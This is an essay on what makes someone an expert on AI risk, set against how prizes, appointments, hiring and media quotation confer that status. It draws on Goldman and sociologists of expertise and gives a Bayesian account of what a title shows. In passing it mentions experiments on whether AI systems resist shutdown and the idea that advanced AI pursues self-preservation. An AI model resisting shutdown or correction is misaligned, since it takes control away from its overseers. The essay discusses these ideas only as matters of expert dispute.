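# Reputed and Real Experts on AI Risk: Who Confers Expert Status and What It Is Worth

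## Being an expert and being reputed to be one

Experts on AI risk are people who study the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) could do, or whom others consult about it. The worst harm under discussion is an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. None has happened, and researchers disagree enormously about how likely one is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives two prominent researchers as examples. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, puts it at effectively zero.

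Officials appointing a panel, journalists looking for someone to quote and citizens wondering whom to believe can rarely check the technical arguments themselves. They rely on signs that someone else has checked them, such as a prize, a government appointment or a job at a well-known company. Any act that marks a person as an expert is a conferral, and whoever performs it is a conferrer. A conferral shows that someone thought well of a person's knowledge, or at least found it useful to appear to, but it does not establish that the person has that knowledge.

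### Goldman's two senses of "expert"

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the distinction its standard form in a paper about how laypeople should choose between rival experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, sets aside violinists, billiards players and others whose expertise is mainly a skill, and concentrates on people who know more than others about some subject and can work out answers to further questions about it. An objective expert is someone who really is like this. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an objective expert, whether or not they are right. Goldman defines the objective sense first and builds the reputational one out of it, so a reputation for expertise is a belief about something other than the reputation, and it can be false. (Some theorists reject this order and hold that a community's recognition is what makes the expert.)

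Goldman's account of the objective sense is "veritistic", or truth-linked. An expert has more true beliefs about the subject than the vast majority of people, fewer false ones, or both. If nearly everyone is full of errors about a subject, a person could pass that test by avoiding just a few of them, so Goldman also requires a substantial body of truths, though he admits that nobody can say exactly how substantial. A later paper, Goldman (2016), in *Expertise*, gives the example of an astronomer who has just discovered a distant planet and knows three things about it. The astronomer knows more about that planet than anyone else, but Goldman doubts that three truths make an expert. Experts must also be able to apply what they know to new questions, by finding the relevant part and reasoning from it, or by using instruments and databases.

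The comparative condition is hard to state correctly. Grundmann observes in *Experts* that if experts need only have more true beliefs or fewer false ones than most people, a sceptic who believes almost nothing about a subject qualifies, because he has almost no false beliefs about it. Changing "or" to "and" excludes real experts, because a working scientist holds many beliefs about the field, some of them wrong, while an uninterested layperson holds hardly any. Grundmann then requires the ability to form many beliefs reliably, but this still admits Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can get answers from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Grundmann concludes that experts must have more evidence than most people, must reason from it better, and must be sufficiently competent as a result. In any field that reporters cover, a commentator who faithfully relays what researchers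 think is like Max, and will say many true things without being able to add to them.

Eder and Brössel note in *Experts* that no definition of "expert" is widely accepted. But Goldman and Grundmann agree that a person's reputation does not settle whether they are an expert. Goldman gives an example of expertise without a reputation. Someone who has just arrived in a town may be able to solve problems that defeat everyone there, yet have no reputation because nobody knows them. Watson, in *Expertise and Society*, describes people who are reputed to be experts but are not, because they obtained a professional post or a coveted credential without the competence that other experts would expect of its holder.

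Goldman infers that "mere reputation has little or nothing to do with actual expertise". This is fair as a point about definitions but would be too strong as one about evidence. Smoke is neither necessary nor sufficient for fire, yet people are right to take notice of it. *Wiser Together*, a paper on the theory of reputation, treats a speaker's reputation as evidence that hearers use every day, since they seldom deal with anyone completely anonymous. The strength of this evidence depends on how the reputation came about.

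Goldman's 2001 paper also separates two kinds of question. Primary questions are the ones that researchers in a field chiefly want to answer, such as "Will advanced AI systems escape human control?" Secondary questions concern the evidence and arguments that bear on the primary ones, and what prominent researchers make of them. An example is "Which experiments have tested whether AI systems resist shutdown, and who finds the results persuasive?" An expert in the strong sense knows an unusual amount about both. Goldman concedes a weak sense too, which covers someone who knows the secondary questions thoroughly but may be largely wrong on the primary ones. Grundmann would rather call such a person an expert on a different subject, the literature.

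Yampolskiy puts the likelihood of catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun puts it at zero. These estimates cannot both be near the truth, so the two men cannot both be experts on this question in the strong sense, though both could be in the weak sense. A reader who finds either name on a list of experts usually cannot tell which sense the compiler meant.

### The questions inside "AI risk"

"AI risk" also covers several subjects. People who work on it need to know how AI models work, including how developers train them and why they fail, and how fast they are improving. They also need to know how institutions such as companies, regulators and armies behave when a powerful technology reaches them. An estimate of how likely disaster is draws on all of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the assessment of loss of control in a similar way: assessors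 have to forecast what AI systems could do to undermine control, study how often and why the systems would do it, and allow for people who deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Working in a machine learning laboratory is a good way to learn about the systems, but much less obviously a good way to learn how people and institutions behave.

People who know how models work may still not know the arguments about catastrophe. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 replies. Every respondent knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the phrase. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, and much of the case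 for worrying about loss of control depends on it. The safety researchers in the sample, in turn, were less familiar with difficult machine learning concepts.

These figures are rough. One person in ten replied, only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme. The paper's abstract also gives a figure for instrumental convergence (only 21% had heard of it) that does not match its table. Knowing a term takes little expertise, and the survey cannot show which group is right about the danger. But it does suggest that someone can be accomplished in one of these subjects and a near-beginner in the other.

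In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate past forecasts on short-run questions, mostly about politics and economics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with events. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the specialists had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. On three other tests of AI models, both groups gave less than a 50% chance to the scores that the models went on to achieve. One such miss could easily be chance, but four in the same direction suggest that both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, the specialists by less but still by a lot.

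Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize and whom the press calls the "Godfather of AI", misjudged how institutions would behave. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do their tasks better within five years, or ten at most. Nobody objected, including Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, two other eminent AI researchers who were on stage. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*. The prediction that AI would take over the reading of medical images was within Hinton's expertise, and Gans judges it right in direction though incomplete. The advice to stop training radiologists depended on things outside that expertise, including regulation, insurance and the rest of a radiologist's job (diagnosis takes up only about a third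 of it).

Ten years later, the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10%, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid still paid for a scan only if a licensed physician made the final reading. Hinton has since explained that he was speaking only about image analysis.

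Arguments about AI catastrophe often go beyond the speaker's own field. A machine learning researcher who says that humans will probably lose control of AI relies partly on knowledge of models and partly on assumptions about whether companies will slow down and governments will step in. A historian of arms control might know more about those assumptions. So the researcher may be an objective expert on how models work but only a reputed expert on the likelihood of disaster. *What Do Experts Know*, a philosophical essay on relying on experts, describes an expert's position becoming "contaminated" by elements from outside the expert's own area. Listeners easily miss the change of subject because the same person is speaking, with the same title.

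### The missing outcome

The likelihood of catastrophe differs from the other questions because nobody has a track record on it: no catastrophe has occurred to check past answers against. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, which hardly anyone can assess now but anyone in the street will be able to check on the day. Nobody would be left to check a prediction of human extinction. A decade without catastrophe would settle little, since it is compatible with forecasts of both 1% and 20%. Even a catastrophe that people survived would be a single event, and whoever had predicted it most loudly would look good whether they were skilled or lucky. Accuracy on other questions has not been a substitute so far. In the 2022 tournament the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant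 correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run existential risk, so picking out the most accurate forecasters does not pick out one view of the danger. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, goes further, arguing that extinction by AI is so unlike anything people have forecast before that there is no evidence of any forecaster's skill at predicting it.

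Goldman's 2016 paper acknowledges that observers may be unable to tell whether someone was an expert until decades or centuries after that person's death. He replies "such is life", since the facts exist even when they are hard to discover. This reply preserves the definition, but it does not help an official who has to choose a panel next month using indirect ways of judging.

It is also possible that nobody has reached Goldman's threshold on this question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that there is still too little evidence to determine reliably whether and how today's AI capabilities would grow into a risk of losing control. Grundmann contrasts Ptolemy with Franz Gall, both of whom were badly wrong by modern standards. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer for his time, although he did not know that the earth goes round the sun. Gall read people's characters from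 the shape of their skulls, and he was never an expert at it because a skull does not contain that information. People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe could turn out to be experts for their time, like Ptolemy, or not experts at all, like Gall.

### Who confers the reputation

Governments, prize bodies and survey researchers confer expert status anyway. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026). Prize bodies honoured Hinton and Bengio for technical work, and both now bring those honours to debates about extinction. Survey researchers choose whose answers count as expert opinion. Field, for instance, required a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or one accepted paper. Survey results can then reach a wide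 audience. Sandle (2026), for example, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models, confer standing by hiring people, and the media do so by quoting them. Both played a part in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post viewed 24.1 million times that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) covered his warning and others that followed it, with "9 AI Experts" in the headline. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported support from better-known figures such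 as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Later that month, CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) put the question to guests it also called AI experts.

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. That is good evidence that he knows how companies build models, and he was well placed to hear what his colleagues fear. It is much weaker evidence about whether their fears are correct. The value of any of these titles as evidence depends on which question the conferrer was able to judge, and on how much more often such recognition goes to people who know the answer than to people who do not.

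## Whether recognition by a community makes someone an expert

Goldman treats expertise as something people have whether or not anyone has noticed it. Many sociologists and some philosophers disagree. On their view, called the attributional account, a person becomes an expert when some group accepts them as one, much as a person becomes a club's treasurer when the members elect them. If this account is right, an official who wonders whether a widely quoted and consulted AI researcher is really an expert has misunderstood the word, because being quoted and consulted is what makes the researcher an expert.

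The usual slogan for the attributional account comes from the philosopher Matt Stichter's *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts* (2015): if someone loudly declares "I'm an expert", we can always answer "Only if we say you are". Goldman quotes this line as representative of the account, which he rejects. The account needs a better defence than this slogan, which is also a poor guide to Stichter's own position. Stichter starts from the idea that having expertise in some skill makes someone an expert, and uses psychological research on how people acquire skills to find out what having expertise involves.

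### Experts and their clients

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2016), in *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies*, defines experts by what they do for others. (He is not the philosopher Grundmann who defines them by their evidence and reasoning.) Experts stand between the people who produce knowledge and the people who have to act on it. They interpret a situation for a client and advise on what to do first. Researchers can wait for better evidence, but a minister with a deadline needs help deciding which available knowledge is good enough to act on. A scientist who never advises anyone may know a great deal but is not an expert in this sense, and neither is someone who advertises their advice but finds no clients. Grundmann quotes an earlier writer, Martin, who called expertness a "badge" that experts cannot make for themselves and have to receive from a client.

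Clients also judge experts. Professional bodies certify engineers, and other scientists review a scientist's papers, but an expert answers mainly to whoever asked for the advice. Grundmann cites Aristotle's remark that the guest is a better judge of a feast than the cook.

This improves on the slogan because it explains why recognition should matter, since an adviser needs someone who agrees to listen. The account works best where clients can find out how the advice turned out. A company that hires a consultant can see whether its costs fell, and Grundmann notes that a consultant's past achievements count for a lot. An official who asks for the probability of an AI catastrophe has to judge the advice before the outcome is known. Grundmann also observes that clients often consult scientists on matters only loosely related to what those scientists know best, because doing so brings prestige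 and legitimacy. Recognition given for that reason is better evidence of the client's needs than of the expert's knowledge.

A definition of expertise can refer to clients without referring to reputation. Goldman proposes in *Expertise*, published in *Topoi*, that experts have the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems they could not solve alone. An unknown researcher whom nobody has consulted could still have that capacity. Michel Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, defines experts without reference to clients, by their ability to advance their discipline. An official choosing a panel would like members with both abilities, but a brilliant theorist may be very bad at explaining to ministers what follows from the theory.

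### Who accepts the expert, and who pays

"Client" covers both a patient choosing a doctor and a ministry with a research budget. In *What is the Problem with Experts?*, Stephen Turner (2001) starts from a worry about democracy. Citizens in theory rule themselves, yet they depend on people whose knowledge they do not share, and the state pays some of those people and gives their opinions special standing. Part of Turner's answer, which he takes from the sociologist Robert Merton, is that the public makes the final judgment, since it can accept or reject what experts claim and does reject many of them.

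Turner therefore sorts experts by audience. *What Is An Expert That A Person May Trust Her?*, by the philosopher Gloria Origgi (2015), summarised his scheme as five kinds of expert, in a passage that Tim Hayward later quoted. The last column of the table adds examples from the AI risk debate.

| Who accepts the expert's authority | Turner's examples | In the AI risk debate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone in a society | Doctors, physicists | Hinton and Bengio, on neural networks |
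| Individuals who have come to trust that person | Authors of self-help books, consultants | Podcasters and newsletter writers with their own following |
| Only members of the expert's own group | Theologians of a single sect | Researchers whose standing comes from specialist forums |
| The public, with support from parties who want it to accept the opinions | Think-tank staff, researchers whom political foundations pay | Spokespeople for companies and for donor-funded campaigns |
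| Bureaucracies with discretionary powers | Officials who specialise in an administrative question | Staff of government AI institutes |

Doctors and physicists are generally accepted as experts partly because outsiders can see their results. Hinton and Bengio have similar acceptance for their work on neural networks, since anyone can now use a system that relies on it. They lack that acceptance on the question of extinction, where LeCun, whose standing in machine learning matches theirs, rejects their conclusion. So one person can be Turner's first kind of expert on one question and his second or third kind on another, and readers can't tell which from a headline that just says "expert".

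People also move between the kinds. Paul Christiano wrote for years for readers of specialist forums about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2024 the US government made him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. The appointment made a bureaucracy his audience but did not add to his knowledge. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding for the field overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. That shift also moves some researchers from the fourth kind towards the fifth.

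A person's place in the table depends on whose approval they needed. Gaining approval from a small circle of like-minded people is easier than convincing sceptics.

### Expertise as a network

Turner and Reiner Grundmann both treat expertise as something a person has, even though they let an audience decide who has it. Gil Eyal, also a sociologist, separates expertise from the person. His 2013 article *For a Sociology of Expertise* distinguishes experts, the people who successfully claim a task as theirs, from expertise, which is everything that has to be in place before anyone can perform the task. Eyal treats expertise as a network that includes people, tools, concepts and institutions. His main case is the steep rise in autism diagnoses.

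The child psychiatrist Leo Kanner described autism in 1943, and for decades it remained a rare diagnosis. American doctors commonly advised parents of intellectually disabled children to send them to residential institutions, whose staff had little reason to ask which of the children were autistic. Around 1970 those institutions began to empty. Children stayed at home instead, and special schools, clinics and early-treatment programmes opened to serve them. The people who ran them needed to know what was different about each child and what might help.

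Parents had their own reasons to want change, because many psychiatrists had blamed autism on cold mothers. Bernard Rimland, a psychologist with an autistic son, attacked that theory in a 1964 book, which included a checklist for parents to fill in about their child's behaviour. The checklist turned mothers' observations at home into data that researchers could compare across many children. Behavioural therapists such as Ivar Lovaas trained parents to carry on the treatment themselves, which gave the therapists helpers and the parents a standing that psychiatrists had denied them. As the therapies and checklists reached more kinds of children, the definition of autism widened, more children fitted it, and more parents and therapists joined in.

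No single profession controlled the result. A checklist is useless without somebody who watches the child all day, and a diagnosis achieves little where no school or clinic will act on it. Eyal's network account differs from the attributional one because a network's ability to perform its task does not depend on what anybody thinks of it. But the account does not by itself separate good networks from bad ones. The psychiatrists who blamed mothers also had clinics, concepts and a literature, yet they were wrong. The parents could notice failure, because a mother could see whether her son had begun to speak.

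### The network around AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton took a similar approach to AI safety. Their 2024 ethnography, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, is about people who work on catastrophic risks from AI, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Ahmed and her colleagues call the people they studied an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and ask how the community keeps itself going.

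Ahmed described the team's research methods in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. They began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which later went bankrupt. They examined the community's career advice and web forums, and Ahmed interviewed people in or close to the community. In a companion project, researchers were asked what working on alignment involves day to day and how they know whether they are making progress.

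The study covers four kinds of activity, beginning with forums and career advice. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, summarise a talk in which Ahmed described the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Members use them to record the community's knowledge very quickly. Only people whom the moderators consider experts may contribute to the Alignment Forum, so it works partly like an academic journal. On Overthink, Ahmed added that researchers build on one another's forum posts without peer review because they feel the matter is urgent. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists jobs that it thinks will reduce the risk, at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and in the British government. A student can go from a campus reading group to a fellowship and then to a job at one of these companies, adding a credential to their CV at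 each stage.

People also use platforms such as Metaculus to forecast when AI will reach various abilities. Valenzuela and Harding report Ahmed's view that these forecasts motivate researchers and attract recruits, especially when AI improves faster than predicted. Research matters most to the community's survival. Much of it comes from AI companies and from nonprofits that effective altruists fund, and much of the technical work appears at ordinary computer science conferences. Prize competitions with large rewards attract AI researchers from outside the community, though Ahmed considered the competitions the least important of the four activities.

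The field of AI risk has all the parts of a network in Eyal's sense: people, tools such as forecasting platforms, concepts such as alignment, and institutions that train and employ newcomers. Someone who leaves the network loses some of the ability it gave them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, still knows how the company trained its models up to that point, but he can no longer run experiments on the next one. His knowledge will go out of date quickly, even though he will always be a former Anthropic researcher.

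The network seems to have fewer ways of noticing failure than of recruiting people. Forecasting platforms provide one, since forecasts about next year's models can be checked next year, and independent checks on research would provide another. Keivan Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations properly. This was a pilot in which Navaie coded every paper alone, and finding none in a sample of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, so it shows only that such checks are uncommon. The result is still troubling because the field cannot wait for the outcome it studies to test its claims.

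On Overthink, Ahmed called the community's fears speculative and wanted interviewers to ask its leading figures what everyone stands to lose if they are wrong. Her description of the community's habits does not depend on that opinion, and other writers describe similar habits. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their giving to work on AI safety, neglected tropical diseases and cultured meat. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built an intellectual world outside the universities and perhaps lost some of the universities' strengths. A community can maintain itself in all these ways and still be right. Molecular biologists, for example, also have favourite textbooks, prizes and a route from student society to laboratory.

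### Expertise as something real

Harry Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, complain that sociologists have become so good at studying how people attach the label "expert" that they can no longer say who deserves it. One result is what they call the expert's regress, in which the experts are whoever turned out to be convincing, so nobody can identify them until the dispute is over. Politicians have to choose their advisers before then. Eyal (2019), in *The Crisis of Expertise*, compares research and policymaking to a three-lane highway, with pure research in the slow lane and law and policy in the fast one. The middle lane is the science that regulators use, where people have to set thresholds and acceptable levels of risk before the research is finished. Most public fights over experts take place there. Estimates of AI risk belong in this middle lane.

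Collins and Evans want to treat expertise as something real that a person acquires through experience and that others can fail to recognise. Their best illustration is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated the hills there, government scientists advised on how to deal with it but ignored what the farmers knew about sheep and the land they grazed. The farmers had no relevant certificates, but Collins and Evans consider them experts by experience whom the authorities had overlooked. They refuse to call this "lay expertise", which they consider a contradiction in terms. They also insist that such experts form small specialist groups, so the case gives no reason to think that everybody is an expert.

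They distinguish two main types of expertise in their later book, according to a review in American Scientist (2008). People with contributory expertise have enough skill and unwritten know-how to take a full part in an activity, such as running experiments in a branch of physics. People with interactional expertise can talk about the activity as insiders do but cannot carry it out. Collins himself has interactional expertise. He spent so long among physicists searching for gravitational waves that he can pass for one of them in conversation, though he cannot run their experiments or follow all the mathematics. Both types come from spending a long time among people who already have the skill.

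Someone judging a speaker on AI risk can ask whether that person has trained or tested large models, or negotiated a regulation, or has only talked at length with people who have. Overthink's hosts introduced Ahmed as a specialist in AI safety, but one of them also explained, correctly, that her expertise is in the communities that work on AI safety rather than in how to make AI safe. A good reporter on the AI companies may likewise have interactional expertise, which is enough to explain what researchers think and why.

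Collins accepts that immersion in a community does not guarantee true beliefs. In *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups*, he says that an expert can be wrong, and he objects to defining experts as people with more true beliefs than others, because experts are always disagreeing. This makes expertise much easier to identify, since nobody has to wait for the facts. It also means that someone who has spent twenty years among astrologers might count as an expert in astrology, and whether to believe that person depends on whether astrologers have found anything out. Nobody has spent twenty years in a practice whose members learned from AI catastrophes. Immersion can therefore give someone real knowledge of models, or of the arguments, and still leave open how much that knowledge is worth on the main question.

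The reviewer in American Scientist raises a different difficulty, which is deciding which fields are relevant. When thousands of people sued over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug they said caused birth defects, American judges had to choose among epidemiology, animal experiments, chemistry and the statistical pooling of earlier studies. A test of immersion in one speciality could not have settled that choice. Forecasting an AI catastrophe raises a similar problem, because specialists in machine learning, security and politics all have some claim to the subject.

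Goldman also defends realism against more hostile critics, followers of Michel Foucault and Jürgen Habermas, who have argued that the neutral knowledge experts claim to have is really ideology, and that a "fact" is whatever people agree to count as one. Goldman replies that if the experts' claims are false, the people making them are pseudo-experts, which is a reason to replace them with more accurate people, not to give up on expertise. He also explains why we sometimes call people experts without believing them. Speakers can temporarily adopt someone else's point of view, as a novelist does with a character, and call a person an expert out of deference to their rank. A journalist who writes "AI experts warn" may mean only that others regard these people as experts.

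The reply defends the concept well. But calling someone a pseudo-expert requires knowing that their claims are false, and in a dispute about AI catastrophe, people disagree about which claims are false.

### Whether experts need the public's trust

In a milder version of the attributional account, trust is one of the things an expert needs, but only in subjects that affect the public, such as health. Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik argued for this version using a case from the COVID-19 pandemic. Britain's vaccination committee declined to recommend the vaccine for children aged 12 to 15, citing uncertainty about its safety, while the American public health agency recommended it. Jamie Watson's *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (2025) sets out their argument and replies to it.

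Giubilini and his co-authors say that in a case like this the public has no impartial way to tell which experts are right. Counting the experts on each side is unreliable, because bad incentives can produce a majority. Fluency in the specialists' language is not enough either, because a fluent specialist may ignore what the public has at stake. They conclude that, on matters of public interest, a person has an expert's authority only if the public believes them to be reliable, though they do not claim that this belief is sufficient. They advise experts to earn trust by being humble, honest, and open about their uncertainty and disagreements.

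Watson points out that if nobody can be an expert without the public's trust, the public can never be wrong to distrust an expert, because anyone it distrusts is no longer an expert. Giubilini and his colleagues could not then regret the loss of trust in public health experts, which was their original concern. Watson also asks how many laypeople have to trust someone, and whether creationists and Darwinists would both have authority if large parts of the population trusted both. He thinks his opponents must mean the weaker claim that experts have authority when the public sees reasons to trust them, and he argues against that too.

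Watson argues, in part, that authority over what people should believe differs from power over what they do. A ruler whom nobody obeys has no power, but someone with a better view of a street knows more about what is happening there even if nobody listens. Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, was still correct. Watson also doubts that openness produces trust. When hackers released emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in 2009, many readers mistook ordinary scientific discussion for misconduct. Frauds can also fake humility as easily as they fake anything else.

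His positive case rests on how experts reach agreement, through long training, independent review and the scrutiny of rivals. Where those processes have worked, a consensus is much more than a count of opinions. In AI risk they have had less time to work, and some of the research bypasses them. Watson thinks laypeople should suspend judgement when the specialists in a field are split, as they are here. That may be right for beliefs, but a government still has to decide whether to regulate AI, and if it does nothing while it suspends judgement, it has in effect chosen not to regulate.

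Giubilini and his co-authors have a stronger case when the question is what to do. Watson himself distinguishes disagreement within a field about the facts from disagreement between people with different aims. A surgeon may know best whether an operation will relieve a patient's pain, but the patient may still refuse it because recovery would mean six months without seeing the grandchildren. Likewise, AI researchers who say in a survey that they favour slowing development are combining a belief about the danger with a judgement about how much benefit to give up to avoid it, and the public has as much right to make that judgement as they do.

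The public may still be a poor judge of how to achieve its aims. Watson recalls that in 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation. Environmental groups forced the company to dismantle it on land instead. Everyone involved later accepted that sinking it would have done less harm to the environment, which the campaigners were right to want to protect.

### When a community chooses wrongly

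Suppose a government appoints a panel of people whom everyone takes for experts on AI catastrophe, but who all misunderstand how AI systems work. Most people would say that the government had chosen wrongly. Defenders of the attributional account might reply that a wider or later community would withdraw its recognition, but that community's judgment would be another attribution and could also be mistaken. Franz Gall, who read people's characters from their skulls, had many admirers in his day. If recognition makes someone an expert, Gall was an expert until his admirers lost interest, even though his understanding of character had not changed.

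They might say instead that the government failed by its own standards, because it wanted people who understood AI systems and appointed people who did not. This reply is sensible, but it judges experts by what they understand, which is Goldman's view.

A better defence is to treat "expert" as the name of an office. An incompetent judge is still a judge, and the members of the panel would likewise be experts, though bad ones. This view is consistent, and people often use the word that way. But "expert" then no longer implies knowledge, so the official who wanted knowledge still has to ask which experts are competent. Goldman was asking the same question when he asked who is an expert. The choice between the two uses of the word therefore makes very little difference to anyone choosing a panel.

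Realists have the opposite problem of explaining why recognition matters so much if it is not part of expertise. It matters partly because people need it to do an expert's job, much as a surgeon needs a hospital to operate. *Expertise and Society* describes how people whom other experts do not accept may get no degree, no publications and no place in a professional society. Being excluded in these ways does not reduce what they know.

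Recognition can also help someone gain expertise. Goldman mentions an enthusiast who becomes an expert on the history of opera without taking a single class. Someone could learn the published arguments about AI catastrophe the same way. But nobody can study an AI company's unreleased models unless the company hires them or gives them access, and those who get in learn things that outsiders cannot. Realists can accept that some of these people's competence results from recognition, because something can cause expertise without being part of what expertise is.

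People recognized as experts can be competent even when whoever recognized them was a poor judge. If a frontier AI company chose its researchers by lottery from a list of good programmers, three years later those researchers would know a great deal about how its models work. But the company would have no better grounds than before for claiming that they know whether those models will cause a catastrophe.

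## How much a conferred title can show about competence

A title is evidence of competence only if the conferrer is more likely to choose competent people than incompetent ones, and it is strong evidence only if the difference is large. If a company hired by lottery, for example, outsiders could infer nothing about new recruits' competence from their being hired, because competent and incompetent applicants would be equally likely to be picked.

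The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a conferral, it is:

likelihood ratio = P(chosen, if competent) ÷ P(chosen, if not competent)

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form when we express the probabilities as odds:

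odds of competence after the conferral = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, as when titles are assigned by lottery. A ratio below 1 would mean that the conferrer favored incompetent people, so the title would be evidence against its holder's competence.

### A worked example

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 1,000 people present themselves as experts on some question about AI, and 200 of them are competent to answer it. A panel assesses them all and picks 120 of the competent people (60%) and 80 of the others (10%). Someone the panel picked therefore has a 60% chance of being competent, compared with 20% for the whole group. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 10, or 6, which means that being picked multiplies the odds of competence by 6, from 1:4 to 6:4. The table compares this panel with some other conferrers.

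| Group of candidates | Competent | Not competent | Share competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The panel's choices | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| People the panel passed over | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Choices of a conferrer who responds only to fame | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| Choices of both the panel and a second, independent panel of the same quality | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Choices of both the panel and a second panel that copies it | 120 | 80 | 60% |

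If competent people are no more famous than the rest, the conferrer who responds only to fame picks 30% of both groups. If they are more famous, fame is some evidence of competence, but the title adds no further evidence for anyone who already knew the person was famous.

Giving a title to incompetent people reduces its value more than overlooking competent ones does. If 20% of candidates are competent, a generous panel that picks 90% of the competent candidates and 30% of the others has a likelihood ratio of 3, and only 43% of its choices are competent. A strict panel that picks 20% of the competent candidates and 2% of the others chooses far fewer people, but 71% of them are competent. Being left off the strict panel's list means very little, since 17% of the people it rejects are competent, close to the 20% among all candidates.

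The result also depends on how many of the candidates are competent. If only 10 of the 1,000 were, the original panel would pick 6 of them along with 99 others, so a person it picked would have about a 6% chance of being competent. Perhaps nobody can yet estimate the likelihood of AI catastrophe well, in which case every expert a panel appoints on the subject is a mistake, however carefully the panel chooses.

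Finally, a title's likelihood ratio depends on the claim it is used to support. Jacob Coxon's former job at Anthropic is strong evidence that he can train models, but it may be almost no evidence that he can estimate the chance of human extinction.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between rival experts. The layperson can listen to their arguments, count how many other experts agree with each of them, find out how other experts rate them, look for interests or biases that might distort their judgement, and check their track records. Goldman counts degrees, professional accreditation and work experience as ratings by other experts, and titles mostly belong in the same category. He assumes that a certifying body passes trainees once they have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that it considers fundamental.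 A credential therefore shows that its holder agrees with the certifiers on the fundamentals, and it is worth little if the certifiers are wrong about them. A fellowship in AI alignment presumably selects for people who accept the main arguments for working on alignment, so its graduates' belief in those arguments is only weak evidence that the arguments are right.

### When another endorsement adds nothing

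People with a reputation usually have several titles, but counting each one as further evidence of competence can be a mistake. Goldman gives two examples that show why. In the first, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the subject by polling a thousand of them. In the second, hearing a rumour from a second, third and fourth person does not make it more credible if all of them simply accepted the same story.

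He then proves the point using likelihood ratios. Let H be some claim, and suppose that X believes it and then Y does too. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by this:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

A blind follower is certain to agree with X whether H is true or false, so the second ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X.

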